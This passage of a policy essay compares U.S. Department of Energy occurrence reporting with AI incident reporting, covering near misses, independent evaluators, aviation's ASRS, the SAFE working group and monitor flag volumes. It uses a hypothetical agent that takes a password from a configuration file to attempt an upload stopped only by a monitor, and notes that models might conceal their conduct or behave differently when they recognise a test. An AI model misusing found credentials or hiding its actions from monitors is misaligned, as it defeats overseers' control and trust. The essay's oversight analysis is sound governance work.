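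On Wednesday an engineer repeats the command in an isolated copy of the test with the monitor off. The upload succeeds because the firewall has an exemption for the package server. Only the monitor could have stopped the upload, so the event becomes H3. The company has to call its outside contact again, as DOE requires after a change of category, and must submit a written report within two business days instead of ten. If the team had followed Ruocco's advice to assume the more serious reading when the facts are unclear, it would have chosen H3 on Tuesday.

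To classify the causes of an incident, the company could use the framework in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025). According to Sidhu and colleagues, it sorts causes into system factors such as training, contextual factors such as access to tools, and cognitive errors such as misreading a request. The stray password and the firewall exemption are contextual factors, and staff can fix both within a day. It would take much longer to find out whether the agent misread its task or whether training had favoured finishing a job by any available route.

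The count of controls is the weak point of these criteria, because a team that wants a lower level can count generously. Two rules would help. A control should count only if it is on the written list and somebody has tested it since the last change to the setup. Two monitors that run on the same model should count as one, because they may miss the same things.

### Should near misses leave the company?

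The Frontier Model Forum thinks near misses belong in voluntary channels. It argues that broad mandatory rules would produce so many reports that officials could not find the serious ones, and that companies would share fewer early warnings if sharing might trigger a legal duty. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls it critical to weigh the reliability of reports against the resources needed to process them.

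Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, would go further and require companies to report all incidents, including near misses, according to Sidhu and colleagues. Wei and Heim take a position in between. They found that near-miss systems tend to be voluntary and that safety researchers agree these systems should not punish the people who report. They also cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm, so a system limited to serious harm would have missed nearly all of them.

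The forum is probably right that a government office could not read every blocked command. But a purely voluntary channel has the same drawback as DOE's option to keep Informational events in local systems, which is that nobody outside can tell how many events there are. A developer could avoid both problems by recording every near miss internally and sending out regular counts by type. An official who saw a sudden rise could then ask for the underlying reports.

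### An outside official who receives notices

No agency owns an AI developer's facilities, so the developer has no Facility Representative to call. It could consult an outside adviser, but it would risk very little by ignoring the advice, while a DOE contractor that ignores its representative puts its fee at risk. Even at DOE, a good representative may not be enough to prevent an accident, as the one in Idaho showed.

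Researchers disagree about who should receive AI reports. Wei and Heim found that regulators usually run mandatory reporting by companies, but people may trust a body more if it cannot punish them. Regulators may also avoid asking for reports that would make the regulators themselves look bad. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* proposes mandatory reports to an independent body, which could be a government agency, a professional association or an oversight board.

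*Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI systems in use, favours aviation's separation of airlines, regulators and accident investigators. Without that separation, the paper warns, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators politicize them. DOE is a poor model for this because it owns the sites, writes the rules, fines the contractors and appoints the boards that investigate accidents.

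A developer that does not want to wait for a law could hire an independent evaluator to fill the role of DOE's representative. The company would call the evaluator first about every High event and let it read the whole event log, not just entries the company selected. The evaluator would approve or reject final reports on High events, as DOE's representatives do, and take unresolved disputes to a committee of the board. The weakness of this arrangement is that the company pays the evaluator and can end the contract. A fixed term of several years would help, as would a promise to announce any early termination.

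### Learning and punishment

DOE wants to learn from reports, but it also sets the contractors' fees and can fine them. Wei and Heim report that systems meant for both learning and enforcement are rare, because people hesitate to volunteer their mistakes to an agency that can fine them.

The usual model for a learning system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates pilots, but NASA runs the system and removes identifying details, and the FAA generally cannot use the reports for enforcement. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, the pilot Gabriel Accascina describes using the system after another radio call drowned out part of an instruction. He thought controllers had cleared him into restricted airspace when they had told him to remain clear. He reported the mistake to NASA and received limited immunity for it.

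ASRS has received more than two million reports since 1975, but it has proved hard to copy. The railroad regulator set up a similar program, also run by NASA, and only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined. Some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model suits AI. Developers compete intensely and are reluctant to share technical details, and the industry has almost no labour unions, which help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programs.

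Justin Philip Flores, commenting on Accascina's article, raised two further objections. He thought lawmakers were unlikely to offer AI companies immunity after a summer of late disclosures. He also noted that air traffic controllers can see a stray aircraft without a report, while nobody outside an AI company has a similar view of its systems. Accascina called this a very good point and replied that SAFE would at least create a common record where none exists.

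Much depends on whom the immunity protects. Accascina's covered him personally, and a developer can give its own staff similar protection while the company itself remains liable. It can promise not to discipline anybody who reports a mistake, except for deliberate harm or concealment, and keep incident counts out of bonus decisions. There is some evidence that company liability does good. One study cited by Wei and Heim found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average.

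A developer cannot promise that its reports will stay out of court. In a survey of health care providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from use in lawsuits. Wei and Heim warn that firms worried about litigation may deliberately keep fewer records. Axios notes that the SAFE draft contains no formal legal protection for companies that disclose, so its backers are relying on the existing habit of sharing information in cybersecurity.

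### Public release

DOE's switch from public to restricted reports offers little guidance, because nobody has measured its effect on reporting. For AI, Accascina proposes keeping reports confidential and publishing the lessons by default. ASRS does this through an open database with identities removed and bulletins that any pilot can read. Accascina would allow narrow, documented and temporary exceptions. The company involved could correct errors and point out risks, but would not decide alone whether publication was safe.

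For the blocked upload, the company could publish a lesson explaining that an agent used a password it found in a configuration file, that a firewall exemption left the monitor as the only control, and that the company has removed both faults. None of this reveals how the model works. If commercial software had the same weakness, the company would have to wait to describe it until the supplier had fixed it.

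When an occurrence involves classified information, DOE requires a sanitized version by the same deadline as an ordinary report. An AI developer could likewise require a public version, with confidential details removed, on the same day as the internal report.

AI developers should publish the number of runs alongside their incident counts. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that, without estimates of exposure, nobody can tell whether a system has more incidents because it is more harmful or because it is more widely used. A developer can count its runs fairly easily, whereas DOE has to approximate exposure with hours worked or funding.

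### Sharing between rivals

DOE's contractors compete for contracts, but they work for one customer that can require them to report to the same database. AI developers have no such customer, and so far they have shared information through voluntary agreements.

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share safety information. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have taken part in the pilot. They share information about flaws in models, threats such as attackers, and dangerous capabilities. They may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes. The forum says the first year led to concrete improvements, but its brief gives no details that outsiders could check.

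A developer's own operating mistakes do not fit this agreement well. A firewall exemption, for example, is neither a model flaw nor a dangerous capability, yet another company could easily have the same one. SAFE is closer to DOE's system because it starts from events. Its members would report certain near misses, as well as cases in which an AI system gets into another organization's systems without authorization, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after the operator suspects that the activity is unauthorized. *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (Linux Foundation, 2026) describes the aim as shared learning, without blame or enforcement.

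| Step | DOE, High occurrence | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| First notice | Facility Representative, within 4 hours of discovery | Affected organizations, as soon as possible |
| Written report | 2 business days, to ORPS | 4 business days, confidential, to SAFE |
| Fuller account | 60 calendar days, with any causes found | Preliminary factual report in 30 days, when appropriate; update on repairs in 90 days |

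Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for notifying customers. These deadlines are longer than DOE's but much shorter than recent reporting delays. If SAFE's four-business-day limit started at discovery, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by 18 August, more than three weeks before it emailed the Australian agency.

Accascina mainly criticizes SAFE for having no equivalent of NASA. Companies and other participating organizations would run SAFE, with governments as "non-controlling observers". He wants public institutions to help define the categories before the pilot ends, because the categories will be hard to change later.

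SAFE also plans to recommend security controls. Most DOE lessons get no response, so SAFE could pick a few of its most important recommendations each year and ask members whether each one applies to them and what they will change.

### Event volumes, and models that report or conceal

An AI developer's monitors could produce as many flags in a day as all DOE sites produce reports in a year. Suppose a company runs a million agent tasks a week, its monitors flag 5,000 of them, and 100 of the flags are real violations. Reading every flag for ten minutes would take 833 hours a week, or about 21 full-time staff. Sidhu and colleagues warn that this burden will grow as monitoring expands.

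Staff could read every flag of the most serious kind and a random sample of the rest. If all 5,000 flags were less serious, a sample of 500 would turn up about 10 real violations. That suggests a total of 100, although the true figure could easily be between 40 and 160. This estimate is precise enough to detect a large change.

DOE also lets a site combine repeated finds of old radioactive contamination from routine monitoring into a single report, for example every quarter, as long as the report lists each find with the usual details. A developer could report blocked actions under I1 the same way, with one entry for each type of action and model version, and a link to every case.

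At an AI company, models will file some of the reports. That could help, because a model that watches thousands of tasks can flag problems no employee would see. But unlike a broken gauge at a DOE plant, a model might conceal what it did, as California's law anticipates. A developer should check a model's account of its own conduct before relying on it, and store the logs where the model cannot change them.

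People will still notice things that monitors miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. The study covered commercial services already in operation, so the share could be quite different for tests of new models. Still, the finding is a good reason to keep a simple form that any employee or user can fill in.

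A developer can also measure what share of violations its monitors miss by planting harmless ones in ordinary test runs without telling the people who review the flags. DOE cannot do this, because it would have to cause real accidents, such as electric shocks, to see who reports them. If the monitors catch 40 of 50 planted violations and 100 real ones in the same month, the total number of real violations is probably about 125. It could well be higher, because planted violations may be easier to spot than real ones and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it.
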